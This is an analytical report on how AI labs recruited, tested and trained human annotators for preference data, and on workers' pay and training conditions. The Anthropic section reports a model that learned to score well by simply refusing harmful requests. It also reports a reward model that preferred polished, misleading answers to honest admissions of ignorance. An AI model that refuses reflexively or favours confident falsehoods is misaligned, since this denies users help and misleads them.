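Anthropic selected annotators by how they wrote. It recruited workers in the United States who held the "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. It then looked closely at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. It vetted people from Upwork in a similarly light way. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge replies well, but did not check this against label quality. Anthropic used its chat channel with annotators mainly to discuss pay and technical problems, whereas OpenAI used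 its channel to settle edge cases.

Bai and colleagues gave several reasons for guiding and checking annotators only lightly. They wanted to test whether the training method worked, and did not want to prescribe what counts as helpful. They thought human feedback was most valuable where people's intuitions are easy to express but hard to write down as rules. Spot-checking annotators' writing was simpler than checking their labels. They also hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would give a large, diverse dataset about the same return on its cost as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one.

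When the researchers did check, on about 320 comparisons, annotators agreed with them about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with similar projects. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.26, roughly half of what OpenAI had reached on summaries in 2020. The gap is large even though the sample size leaves an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way and the researchers suspected that the sample was a bad one, because their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set.

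The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, even though it was trained only on the annotators' labels. Individual mistakes probably averaged out, as they had in OpenAI's pooled labels from 2020. This partly supports Anthropic's decision to favor quantity.

Annotators still made some mistakes in common. Anthropic did not expect much fact-checking from them, and they often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work, though a single click would have exposed them. On a set of test comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose the intended answer 86% of the time, against an average of 75% for people in a separate study. But in all three of its most confident errors, it preferred a polished, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case,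 the polished answer explained American presidential elections and gave the number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win, instead of 538. The researchers noted that this answer was unlike anything in the training data because a person had written it. That may be why the reward model preferred it, but the annotators' limited fact-checking could also explain the error.

The resulting assistant was a success by Anthropic's measures. Annotators preferred its replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into that figure. The larger models also did better than their untuned versions on most standard tests and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), adds that models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness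 data were significantly more harmless than models trained on helpfulness data alone.

The instructions for collecting harmlessness data caused a problem. In early versions, annotators tried to provoke harmful replies while choosing the least harmful one. Some found this confusing and made mistakes, and the researchers concluded that they would need clearer instructions if they tried this approach again. In the version they used, annotators always chose the more harmful reply, so each conversation became more harmful and the data held few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. The model could score well by refusing, and it did not learn to explain why a request was harmful or to talk the user out of it. Training annotators better would not have solved this, because they were already doing what the task asked.

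### DeepMind: an entrance test, then one rule at a time

DeepMind's first project was narrower than a general assistant. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model trained to answer questions and back each answer with a passage quoted from a web page. Annotators judged whether an answer was plausible, whether the quotation supported it, and which of two answers was better.

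All the training labels came from a pool of "super raters". The researchers recruited on a public crowdsourcing platform, accepting only people in the UK with English as a first language and at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round, 100 candidates labeled 20 comparisons that the researchers had already labeled. To join the pool, a candidate had to agree with the researchers at least 85% of the time on each of the three judgments, excluding ties. Only 24 passed. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113.

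The test had only twenty items, so without ties, 85% means 17 matches. Someone who would match the researchers on 75% of such items in the long run still has about a 23% chance of getting 17 or more on any one of the three judgments. Passing all three is harder, but some of the 24 may have passed by luck.

Whenever annotators joined a new experiment, they read the instructions and examples, then answered four easy questions. After each question, they saw the correct answer and the reasons for it. DeepMind discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than three right, and about 85% passed. Menick and colleagues describe the questions as both further training and screening.

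Annotators were told not to use a search engine, to treat the model as untrustworthy and, in the version of the task that quoted Wikipedia, to assume that Wikipedia was always right. They had to prefer an answer that was both plausible and supported over one that was not, and to justify each choice in at least seven words.

Annotators rated answers from the best versions of GopherCite both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a harder set that asked for explanations. On TruthfulQA, the model did no better than before. Menick and colleagues explained that a quotation can support a false answer, for instance when the document describes a fictional world. A strict test can find annotators who reliably judge whether answers are plausible and supported, but their ratings still don't measure whether the answers are true.

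DeepMind's next assistant, Sparrow, could hold a conversation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes 23 short rules written for it, such as "Do not offer financial advice". In one task, annotators chose the best of several replies. In another, they saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether it had. Sparrow could also quote evidence from the web next to its reply, so annotators could check a claim without doing their own research. Anthropic's task had relied more on annotators' patience to check claims.

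Annotators first completed 5 to 10 practice tasks that the researchers had written, and after each one they saw the correct answer with an explanation. They then took comprehension checks on examples where the right choice should be clear to anyone who understood the task. DeepMind used data only from annotators who got at least 75% of the checks right. This was an easier bar than 85% agreement with the researchers on ordinary items, because it tested whether annotators understood the instructions more than whether they shared the researchers' taste.

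Even so, annotators agreed on the best of three replies only 67% of the time, again without ties. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure interpreted much like kappa, was 0.44, which Glaese and colleagues called fairly low.

### A small test of specific against general instructions

Of these projects, Sparrow also came closest to comparing heavier and lighter instruction. The researchers collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. Half of the participants aimed to make it break one specific rule, and the rest a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other annotators then judged every conversation against all the rules, including the general one.

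Agreement was 0.53 on the same alpha scale when annotators answered specific questions and the researchers counted a conversation as harmful if it broke any specific rule, compared with 0.37 when annotators answered the general question about the same conversations. The confidence intervals (0.47–0.59 and 0.29–0.46) do not overlap, so the difference is probably real. This result fits OpenAI's experience with "potentially harmful", the question OpenAI had dropped for being too vague.

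The specific questions took far more labor, though, because annotators had to work through many rules per conversation instead of one. There was also no independent standard for which conversations were harmful. At least 19 conversations, about 3% of those from people who had targeted the general rule, contained harms that no specific rule covered, mostly involving misinformation or dangerous information. Annotators judging only by the specific rules would have agreed that these conversations were fine.

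Agreement among annotators was low on subtle rules, such as the one against microaggressions, and Glaese and colleagues suggested that better instructions or training might help. Many of the people who chose between replies had never done the rule task, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without realizing it. The researchers gave this as one reason Sparrow still offered medical and legal advice too readily. They left open how finely to divide the rules. They expected specific rules to be easier to apply, but thought one person could keep only a handful in mind, and never asked annotators to judge more than five at a time.

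### What each approach gained and lost

| Project | How people got in | What they learned first | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Four-part screening, partly on agreement with researchers | Onboarding, long and changing guidelines, chat room | 72.6% among screened annotators, 77.3% among unscreened ones |
| Anthropic's assistant | Spot-checks of their writing | A few sentences on what to prefer | About 63% with researchers |
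| GopherCite | 85% agreement with researchers on a short test | Instructions, examples, four questions with explained answers | No rate for the live work |
| Sparrow | 75% on comprehension checks | 5 to 10 practice tasks with explained answers | 67% among annotators, choosing from three replies |

The last column can't be used to rank the companies, because Anthropic measured agreement between annotators and researchers, while OpenAI and DeepMind measured agreement among annotators. The material and the number of options also differed. If chance agreement for InstructGPT was about 50%, its 72.6% corresponds to a chance-corrected figure of about 0.45, almost the same as Sparrow's.

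OpenAI's approach gave it the most control, since it could decide, and later change, how annotators should trade truthfulness against helpfulness. But any mistake in the guidelines reached every annotator at once, and the hedging may be an example. The 40 annotators were also chosen for their resemblance to the researchers, so they were unlikely to notice what the researchers had missed. Anthropic quickly collected a lot of varied data without imposing its own definitions, but the labels were noisy and reflected the shared habits of a small group of prolific annotators, who had been given no reason to check web links. GopherCite's entrance test led to consistent labels but turned away three quarters of the applicants in the first round. Sparrow's rules made judgments easier to repeat, but they added work and missed problems the rules didn't cover.

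None of these companies tested its approach against another's. Their papers were about training methods, and the annotators were there to supply data. OpenAI wanted to show that its technique could fit a model to a particular group's preferences, and Anthropic wanted to know if the technique worked at all. Mediocre labels were good enough for this. Glaese and colleagues pointed out that earlier projects had improved their models despite low agreement between annotators. Since the models improved anyway, nobody had an urgent reason to find out how much better the labels could be.

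A proper test of different ways of preparing annotators would have needed two similar groups, prepared differently, to label the same items, but OpenAI was paying for only one label on most comparisons. Before-and-after comparisons would also have meant little, because OpenAI revised its instructions and Anthropic's mix of annotators shifted while it updated its models about once a week.

It was also unclear how to judge which preparation worked best. Scoring annotators by their agreement with researchers favors the group those researchers taught most closely. If annotators score the finished assistants instead, each company's assistant is judged by people that company prepared. Only items with known answers avoid both problems, and none of the four projects reported testing its annotators on them.

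In GopherCite, DeepMind's super raters judged the answers to factual questions. For questions that asked for explanations, DeepMind used new raters who had passed only the four easy questions, and collected six ratings per item instead of three to make up for the ratings it would discard. DeepMind could have measured what the strict entrance test added if both groups had rated the same answers.

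## What have developers disclosed since 2023?

Since 2023, the most detailed accounts of preparing annotators have come from Meta's Llama 2 team, NVIDIA, which releases its preference data for free, and a consortium of Polish research institutes. The companies behind the best-known chatbots have published less about it with each generation of models. Even the detailed accounts mostly cover testing annotators and filtering their labels, with little on teaching them.

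### Llama 2: four entrance tests

Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download it. To tune the chat version, the company collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, as it reports in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, compared answers from two versions of the model, and rated the better one "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better". To work on Meta's data, people had to pass four tests:

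| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three timed parts on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90% on the first part, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, including two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 on the written answers |
| 3 | 31 questions that asked them to grade single answers and rank several answers to one prompt | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
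| 4 | Written answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

Meta's 31-question test required at least 27 matches, or 87%, which is stricter than the 75% OpenAI aimed for with InstructGPT and close to the 85% DeepMind required for GopherCite. Several members of Meta's team answered the questions first to create the answer key, but Meta did not report how often they agreed or how it resolved disagreements. OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other on only 73% of summary pairs. If Meta's questions had been that debatable, one of its own team members would have passed only about one time in 20. Meta therefore probably chose questions with fairly clear answers, so passing showed less about how a person would judge close calls.

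Meta doesn't describe any course, practice round or explanation of wrong answers. It does write that people who scored high enough on the last test "have passed the training", but "training" may just mean the tests, or it may refer to lessons that Meta didn't describe.

It is also uncertain whether everyone who compared answers took these tests. Chalkidis thinks they applied to the people who wrote example answers for an earlier stage of tuning, and considers it unknown whether they applied to preference annotators. However, Meta wrote that it used the tests to select people for "our different data collection tasks", and two of the four tests included ranking answers, so they probably covered both groups.

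The feedback Meta describes is harder to extend to preference work. Content managers reviewed annotations and approved them, corrected small mistakes themselves, or rejected them with notes on what to change. Their checklist covered grammar, following the prompt and consistency with the conversation, which suits written answers but not choices between two answers.

Meta also gave annotators fewer priorities to balance. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had changed the order of priorities between labeling and final evaluation. Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines, and trained a reward model for each. An annotator could prefer the convincing fake doctor's note from the previous section under the helpfulness guidelines and the polite refusal under the safety guidelines, without having to decide whether helpfulness or safety mattered more. In the safety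 task, annotators also marked whether each answer was safe. Meta then excluded every pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one.

Meta reports that annotators agreed more often when one answer was clearly better, but gives no agreement rate. It does report how accurately its reward models predicted labels they had not seen. On Meta's own helpfulness data, the helpfulness model was right on 63% of pairs overall, 81% of pairs where the annotator had marked one answer "significantly better", and 55% of those marked "negligibly better". The same model correctly predicted 75.5% of the labels in OpenAI's summary data and 72% in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

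Meta's annotators were not necessarily less careful. They often compared answers from similar models, which are harder to tell apart, and Meta had mixed outside datasets into the training data. OpenAI's summary data had also shown that a reward model can predict labels well without being a good measure of accuracy.

### Llama 3: more feedback, fewer details

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators held whole conversations with Meta's latest models and compared two answers at each turn. Meta repeated this over six rounds. It also added an editing step, in which annotators could improve the answer they had chosen by rewriting it or telling the model what to fix. Some items therefore had three answers, with the edited one ranked highest.

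Editing could give annotators practice, because they have to find what is wrong with an answer to improve it. But Meta trained its reward model to rank the edited answer above the original, so an edit that introduced an error would train the model to prefer the answer with the error.

Meta writes that its checks on the data let it give annotators "systematic, actionable feedback". Its one example is that it made the prompts more complex as the model improved. It does not describe feedback on the choices themselves, and in its account of the preference data it mentions no entrance tests, agreement targets or agreement rates.

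Meta also changed how it used the four levels of preference. In Llama 2, a stronger preference trained the reward model to put a larger gap between the two responses' scores. Meta dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the dataset grew. It trained only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the rest. An annotator who chose "better" over "slightly better" more readily therefore contributed more pairs than a cautious colleague with the same opinions. This distinction would be an obvious thing to practice, but Meta doesn't mention whether annotators did.

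OpenAI found in 2020 that removing low-confidence labels made its reward model worse. Meta had far more data to spare, but published no comparison showing whether discarding the weaker preferences helped.

### HelpSteer2: how filtering raises agreement

NVIDIA releases its preference data for others to use, so it has a reason to explain how it collected them. *HelpSteer* (2023) used 200 annotators, with one rating each answer. For *HelpSteer2*, Scale AI supplied about 1,000 annotators in the United States, and at least three rated each answer on five scales from 0 to 4. If their helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart, two more people rated the answer. Each annotator rated both answers to a prompt one after the other, because early analysis suggested that this gave better-calibrated scores and made careless work less likely.

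NVIDIA also removed prompts that contained code because its annotators had no expertise in programming. Removing prompts that annotators lack the knowledge to judge can raise accuracy without any training.

The researchers published agreement, as weighted kappa, at three points in the project:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
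| After improvements during the project | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The final filter removed the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. This raised agreement on helpfulness by 0.085, although nobody changed a rating at this stage.

The larger rise, from 0.465 to 0.706, reflects the clearer guidelines, dropped outliers and repeated review described in the first section, as well as the removal of work by annotators who often disagreed with others. Of these changes, only the clearer guidelines could have altered how a given person labeled. Filtering excluded about half of all annotations over the whole project.

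Suppose three annotators rate the helpfulness of the fluent but false answer about Marie Curie from the first section, and give it 1, 4 and 4. Because the ratings differ by three points, two more people rate it, and they give it 2 and 3. NVIDIA's procedure keeps the three closest ratings, 3, 4 and 4, so agreement is now high. But if two people gave it 1 and 2 because they had looked up the prize and found the error, the procedure has discarded the two best-informed ratings. It could also discard two careless ratings, which is probably the more common case, and kappa would rise equally in both cases.

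Some of the edge cases NVIDIA clarified were matters of convention, as was its later rule on ties. One was whether a coherence rating should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. Agreement on coherence stayed low even after NVIDIA settled this, partly because almost every answer was coherent. The average rating was 3.64 out of 4, and when nearly all ratings are the same, chance agreement is high, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply.

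Some evidence suggests that the whole procedure produced more useful data. The researchers trained the same base model on different datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs in which one answer is designated as better. The model picked that answer 88.8% of the time when trained on *HelpSteer2*, 66.1% when trained on the first HelpSteer data, and 73.9% when trained on a much larger dataset that Anthropic had collected with light guidance. But NVIDIA had also used answers from stronger and more varied models, and its reward model learned from detailed ratings, whereas Anthropic's data recorded only which answer annotators chose. The comparison shows that a small, heavily checked dataset can outperform larger ones, but not how much the annotators' preparation contributed.

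NVIDIA reported 0.89 for its 2025 collection, HelpSteer3-Preference, but that figure isn't comparable with the 0.791 here because annotators chose between two answers on a six-level scale instead of rating each one separately.

### PLLuM: the fullest account of teaching

The Polish project behind *PLLuM* described its annotator training more fully than Meta or NVIDIA did. Every annotator completed the practice batch of 100 reference items, received an individual report and took part in the group discussion, as described in the first section.

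The team also assigned prompts on controversial or toxic subjects only to annotators from NASK, a Polish research institute, who had taken extra training in ethical annotation and safety auditing. Outside contractors handled neutral prompts, such as requests to write an email or questions about public services.

Annotators ranked four answers by correctness and helpfulness, and used fluency, safety and other criteria only to separate otherwise similar answers. They could skip up to 40% of ranking tasks and 5% of rating tasks if an item needed specialist knowledge they lacked or they could not verify it with a reasonable internet search. Allowing skips probably improves accuracy because annotators don't have to guess, but it also removes some of the hardest questions from the data, so the model gets less guidance where it may need it most.

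The PLLuM team described agreement among its annotators as high but published no rates. It also did not report the agreement threshold annotators had to meet after practice or how many failed to meet it. Its account is the best public description of a practice batch, but it does not show how much annotators improved.

| Project | Guidelines published | Practice before live work | Agreement target | Feedback during the work |
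|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Summary only | None described, only tests | 80% on one test, 27 of 31 on another | Written comments on rejected work, probably for written answers only |
| Llama 3 | No | None described | None given | Mentioned, without details |
| HelpSteer2 | In full | Process based on the first HelpSteer project, which had a training course | None given | Clarified guidelines on edge cases |
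| PLLuM | Criteria and scales | 100 reference items with reports and discussion | Yes, but no number given | Spot checks and messages to annotators |

None of the four projects reported how often its annotators were right by a standard independent of the people who prepared them.

### The best-known chatbots

Chalkidis read the public documents on six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen. For each model he asked ten questions, one of which was how the company hired, selected and prepared annotators. He graded the answers from 0, for no information, to 4, for complete information. Only GPT, Claude and Llama ever had high-quality documentation, and only for early versions. In all three families, it then declined sharply or stopped.

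I found nothing about annotator onboarding or training in OpenAI's documents after InstructGPT, through those for GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic wrote in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, but it didn't explain how those workers learn the task. The passage on such workers in Anthropic's 2026 system card, quoted in the first section, only lists their tasks.

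Google reported that it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity for some of its data projects and followed industry guidance on responsible sourcing, but it did not describe any testing or training of annotators for Gemini. It gave no information about annotators for Gemma. Alibaba published six criteria for labeling Qwen 2.5 data, including truthfulness and conciseness, but no information about the people who applied them. For Llama 4, Meta said only that it combined human data from vendors with synthetic data.

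The survey is a working paper that Chalkidis last updated in September 2025, and one person did the grading. It leaves out several developers, including Mistral, DeepSeek and the Kimi team. Its scores also depend on how the grader interpreted vague documents. For example, it is unclear who took Meta's tests. But the general pattern doesn't depend on fine distinctions, because most of the later documents contained nothing to grade on this question.

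### Silence in research papers

Academic researchers often leave out the same information. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines how papers on natural language processing describe their annotators. It covers papers from the main conferences and journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics from 2018 to 2025 whose title or abstract contained any of 34 terms, such as "human evaluation" or "crowdworker". A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, filled in a form with 26 categories for each annotation task, which gave 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers.

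Annotator training was reported for 18.7% of the tasks, and guidelines were available to readers for 34.1%. Reports more often included where the annotators came from (90.4%) and how many items they had labeled (86%).

To check the model, twelve of the researchers and their colleagues filled in the same form for 72 tasks from 41 other papers. At least two people read each paper, and they settled disagreements by discussion. On whether a paper reported training, the model matched the agreed answer in 87.5% of cases, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.69. For guidelines, it matched in 72% of cases, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.43. The human readers had agreed with each other even less on guidelines, at 0.33, so the 34.1% figure for guidelines is less reliable than the figure for training.

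If the model was wrong in 12.5% of all tasks and always in the same direction, the true share of papers that reported training could be as low as about 6% or as high as about 31%, which is still a minority. Mistakes in both directions would partly cancel out, so the real figure is probably much closer to 18.7%.

The definition is broad enough to include calibration sessions, trial studies, and earlier hands-on experience with the annotation tool, which need not involve any teaching. The category can be hard to apply. One reader of the Llama 2 paper might count its four tests as trial work, while another might decide that Meta described selection and no training.

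Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their rates may be too high for the field as a whole, because papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract may describe it better than others. Their sample covers tasks as different as marking names in a text and rating poems, and it leaves out company reports such as *Llama 2*, which did not appear at these conferences. The rates therefore reflect what researchers in the field usually report, and there is no separate rate for preference data.

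Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that annotators may have been trained even if a paper doesn't report it. A paper may leave out training because nobody trained the annotators, because the researchers thought the training too routine to mention, or because a vendor did it and the researchers never learned the details. It may also refer readers to an earlier paper that describes the process. NVIDIA based the process for *HelpSteer2* mainly on that of the first HelpSteer project, whose annotators took a training course. Someone who reads only the later of two such papers may wrongly conclude that there was no course.

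Reporting improved between 2018 and 2021. In 2022 the association introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotation, and reporting then improved more slowly. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist brought a substantial immediate gain, perhaps because many authors had already begun to follow the practices it covered. Throughout the period, papers that built a dataset reported more than papers that used people to evaluate a model.

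### Why developers disclose so little

Chalkidis thinks other causes matter more than trade secrecy in explaining why developers disclose so little about training annotators, and Meta's reports support him. In one document, Meta says little about its annotators but explains step by step how it made more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, which would probably help a competitor more than a description of a practice batch would. Developers still have reasons for secrecy, since preference data are expensive and a detailed guideline shows competitors what a company wants its model to do. Of the six model families Chalkidis examined, only Claude has any published preference data, apart from older sets that OpenAI released from its summarization and question-answering projects.

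One of these other causes is a change in what developers consider interesting. Recent reports concentrate on reasoning, images, tools and safety tests. Companies may also have had little new to report about annotators, since the practice batch, explained answers and agreement threshold in the PLLuM project resemble what OpenAI did for summaries in 2020.

The shift to AI feedback is another cause. Meta wrote in 2024 that most of its training data was model-generated. Long documents were too tedious for people to annotate, and synthetic coding data did not depend on how much annotators knew about programming. When annotators lack the expertise for a task, a developer can train them, hire others or use a model. Meta increasingly used a model.

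This explains why reports pay less attention to annotators, but their preparation still matters. For many of the prompts, Meta's model wrote between 10 and 30 answers, and a reward model trained on human comparisons chose the best one as a training example. A mistake that annotators shared could therefore influence many examples that no person had judged. As direct human labels become a smaller part of the data, each one can have more influence on the rest.

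Outsourcing may also explain some of the missing information. Chalkidis links the gap to what he calls labor obfuscation, in which companies hide how much their models depend on human work, and cites journalists' reports of large labeling operations in poorer countries. A company can also leave out details because its vendor has them. In the HelpSteer2 project, Scale AI reviewed the annotations and removed the work of people it considered "untrusted". NVIDIA's researchers could report the resulting annotator agreement, but Scale AI handled most of the daily contact with the project's roughly 1,000 annotators.

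## What do labeling companies and their workers say about training?

Labeling companies do much of the daily work of preparing annotators, as Scale AI did for *HelpSteer2*, and some publish sensible advice on how to instruct people. Workers describe unpaid training, guidelines that keep changing, and deadlines that leave no time to look anything up. Neither the companies' advice nor the workers' complaints include measurements of label quality.

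### What an annotator receives

Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide for people who run annotation projects, recommends one main document that annotators can consult when they start, while they work and when they read feedback. It should contain background on the project, a step-by-step workflow, answers to common questions, a style guide, the reviewers' grading rubric, and examples.

Mercor expects the first version of the instructions to have gaps. Annotators report unclear cases, often in a shared spreadsheet called a clarification tracker, and managers from the vendor and the customer resolve them. Mercor warns against leaving those decisions in a chat channel, because people who join later will struggle to catch up.

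Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* show what such a document can look like for preference data. The annotator receives a few topics in their own field and then works through three steps:

1. Write a clear, open-ended prompt on one of the topics, avoiding yes-or-no questions and very specific ones, and send it to the model.
2. Rank the model's answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order.
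3. Explain the ranking, including any trade-offs between the three.

Someone who followed the first step probably wouldn't ask who the first woman to win a Nobel Prize was, because the question has a short answer that anyone can look up. But questions like that would make it easiest for a developer to check whether the annotator's choice was right.

The second step doesn't determine which response in the Curie pair should rank first. The guidelines define a helpful answer as one that follows the user's instructions and helps solve the task. One annotator could decide that the two graceful paragraphs help more, rank them first, and mention the wrong prize category as a trade-off. Another could decide that a wrong answer doesn't solve the task and rank the clumsy, correct sentence first. NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines have an explicit rule for such cases. Mercor's document is only a template, so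 a project that used it could add a similar rule once annotators had raised the question. A reviewer could at least see from the written explanations how each annotator had interpreted the guidelines.

Examples can also contain mistakes. The sample style guide in Mercor's advice uses the same two sentences about managing stress as examples of both good and bad language.

In 2025, Toloka, another labeling company, supported a small research project in which experienced annotators compared 1,242 pairs of answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. According to Butenko's *Modeling human preference*, the annotators first read the guidelines, completed five training tasks and received detailed feedback on each. They then worked independently, with continuing checks and occasional corrections.

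To rate truthfulness, annotators had to check the models' claims and cite their sources. A task took 10 to 15 minutes on average, partly because annotators also wrote two or three sentences on each of the five criteria. They skipped tasks that would take more than half an hour or needed university-level knowledge. Nobody could do more than 30 tasks a day, so that a few fast workers would not dominate the data.

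The team changed the guidelines during the work. Annotators had trouble judging naturalness, so the team told them to look out for stock openings such as "Certainly! Here's…". That rule probably made annotators more consistent, but it also gave them the team's idea of what "natural" meant. Butenko came to doubt that objective guidelines were possible, because there were too many valid points of view even within the team.

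Toloka then tested how well a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, could predict the annotators' choices. It was right 29.7% of the time on average, 49.6% on overall quality and about 18% on truthfulness. The company calls the scores for truthfulness and safety well below human-level reliability, but Butenko does not report how often two annotators agreed. If annotators often disagreed on truthfulness, noise in the labels would explain some of the model's errors.

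### An agreement rate without a task

OpenTrain AI's *RLHF Services* advertises annotators who "pass live calibration tests" and maintain more than 92% agreement, far above the 73% that OpenAI's own researchers reached on summaries in 2020. But the company doesn't say which task the 92% figure applies to, and its services range from choosing between two answers to tagging failures in them.

How good 92% agreement is depends heavily on the task. For a choice between two answers, where chance agreement is about 50%, it gives a chance-corrected figure of 0.84, which is excellent. If annotators instead tag harmful answers, and each tags 5% of all answers, two people tagging at random at that rate would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of answers. The chance-corrected figure for 92% agreement is then (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, which is barely better than chance.

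A buyer would also want to know whether the company calculated the rate before or after it dropped ties, outlying labels and weak annotators, since NVIDIA raised its agreement rate by filtering alone. The advertised rate doesn't measure accuracy. OpenTrain AI offers to run projects against a customer's "golden set" of reference items, but a score on those only shows how well annotators agree with the customer.

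### What workers report

The most detailed recent account from workers in the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The two groups surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each.

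| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How effective was your training? | 15% highly, 49% moderately, 36% not effective |
| How often do you get tasks for which you lack adequate training? | 20% several times a day, 26% several times a week, 37% at least once a month, 13% never |
| Are the standards for staying in good standing clear? | 14% completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear, 36% very unclear |
| Did you receive pay for training time? | 26% did not |
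| Did you receive pay for qualification tests? | 53% did not |

These percentages don't describe the whole industry. The organizers tested the survey on union members and then spread it through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. The union is also trying to organize many of these workers. Respondents included search quality raters and content writers as well as people who judge chatbots, and the survey doesn't report results for preference work separately.

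The headline finding is that 87% of respondents "regularly" receive tasks for which they lack training. That figure includes people who said this happens sometimes, meaning at least once a month, and the listed answers add up to 83%, not 87%. The 46% who said it happens several times a week or more is a better measure of a regular problem.

The respondents worked for 28 vendors. In interviews, a Telus worker reported receiving weekly scores on quality-control tasks but no training for the complicated ones. A worker at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, said workers received almost no training but had to reach 97% accuracy, and that the guidelines did not cover the range of answers they had to rate.

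The respondents' median wage was $15 an hour, so the survey may be a poor guide to the specialists that companies now recruit. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 an hour or more for people such as lawyers and bankers. These specialists may be better trained, though the article portrays their work as precarious.

### Training without pay

Among respondents, unpaid training was most common for independent contractors, 56% of whom received no pay for it, compared with 10% of full-time employees. A rater in Ohio told the union that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so they don't have to pay for it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with workers on four continents, reports that Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, mostly doesn't pay workers for time spent on training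 and meetings.

In two class actions, workers allege that labeling companies misclassified them as independent contractors and did not pay them for training time. Clarkson Law Firm, which describes the cases in *AI Taskers and Trainers*, filed both in San Francisco, against Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025.

Scale disputed the claims but later agreed to settle for $12.5 million while denying liability. The court has given the settlement preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a blog post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 10, 2020, and February 28, 2026. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether Scale owed anyone pay for training. Gazetteer SF reported that the federal Department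 of Labor dropped its own investigation of Scale in May 2025, on the same day that another former worker sued the company.

Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that the annotators in the Surge case worked on projects for clients including Meta and OpenAI. A newer suit accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers to avoid paying payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*).

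In another suit against Scale, a former Outlier worker says that she typically worked about ten hours a day and was paid for five, partly because time spent on training and reading instructions did not count. If that is accurate, each hour she spent studying the guidelines lowered her effective wage. Unpaid training gives workers a reason to skim the guidelines, or to leave if they can't afford the unpaid hours. Both effects are plausible, but the suits concern wages, and confirming the effects would require comparing labels from paid and unpaid trainees.

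Short projects make the incentive worse. The writer in 凤凰网's feature had an earlier assignment with Mercor, but the company paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Anything she had learned about that customer's standards was then of little use.

### Guidelines that change during a project

Workers complain that guidelines change too quickly and carelessly, though they usually have to change because nobody can foresee every case. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the Guardian's report on people who rate Google's Gemini chatbot for GlobalLogic. One rater, who used the guidelines to choose between two answers, said they changed too quickly for anyone to apply them consistently. The Guardian spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic employees, according to mspohr's Slashdot post about the article, *How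 thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. GlobalLogic declined to comment for an earlier story on its raters in The Nation (2025).

A fact checker in Florida told the union that instructions often went through three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of the unusable work. This is only one person's guess, but it contradicts the usual assumption that bad labels come from bad annotators.

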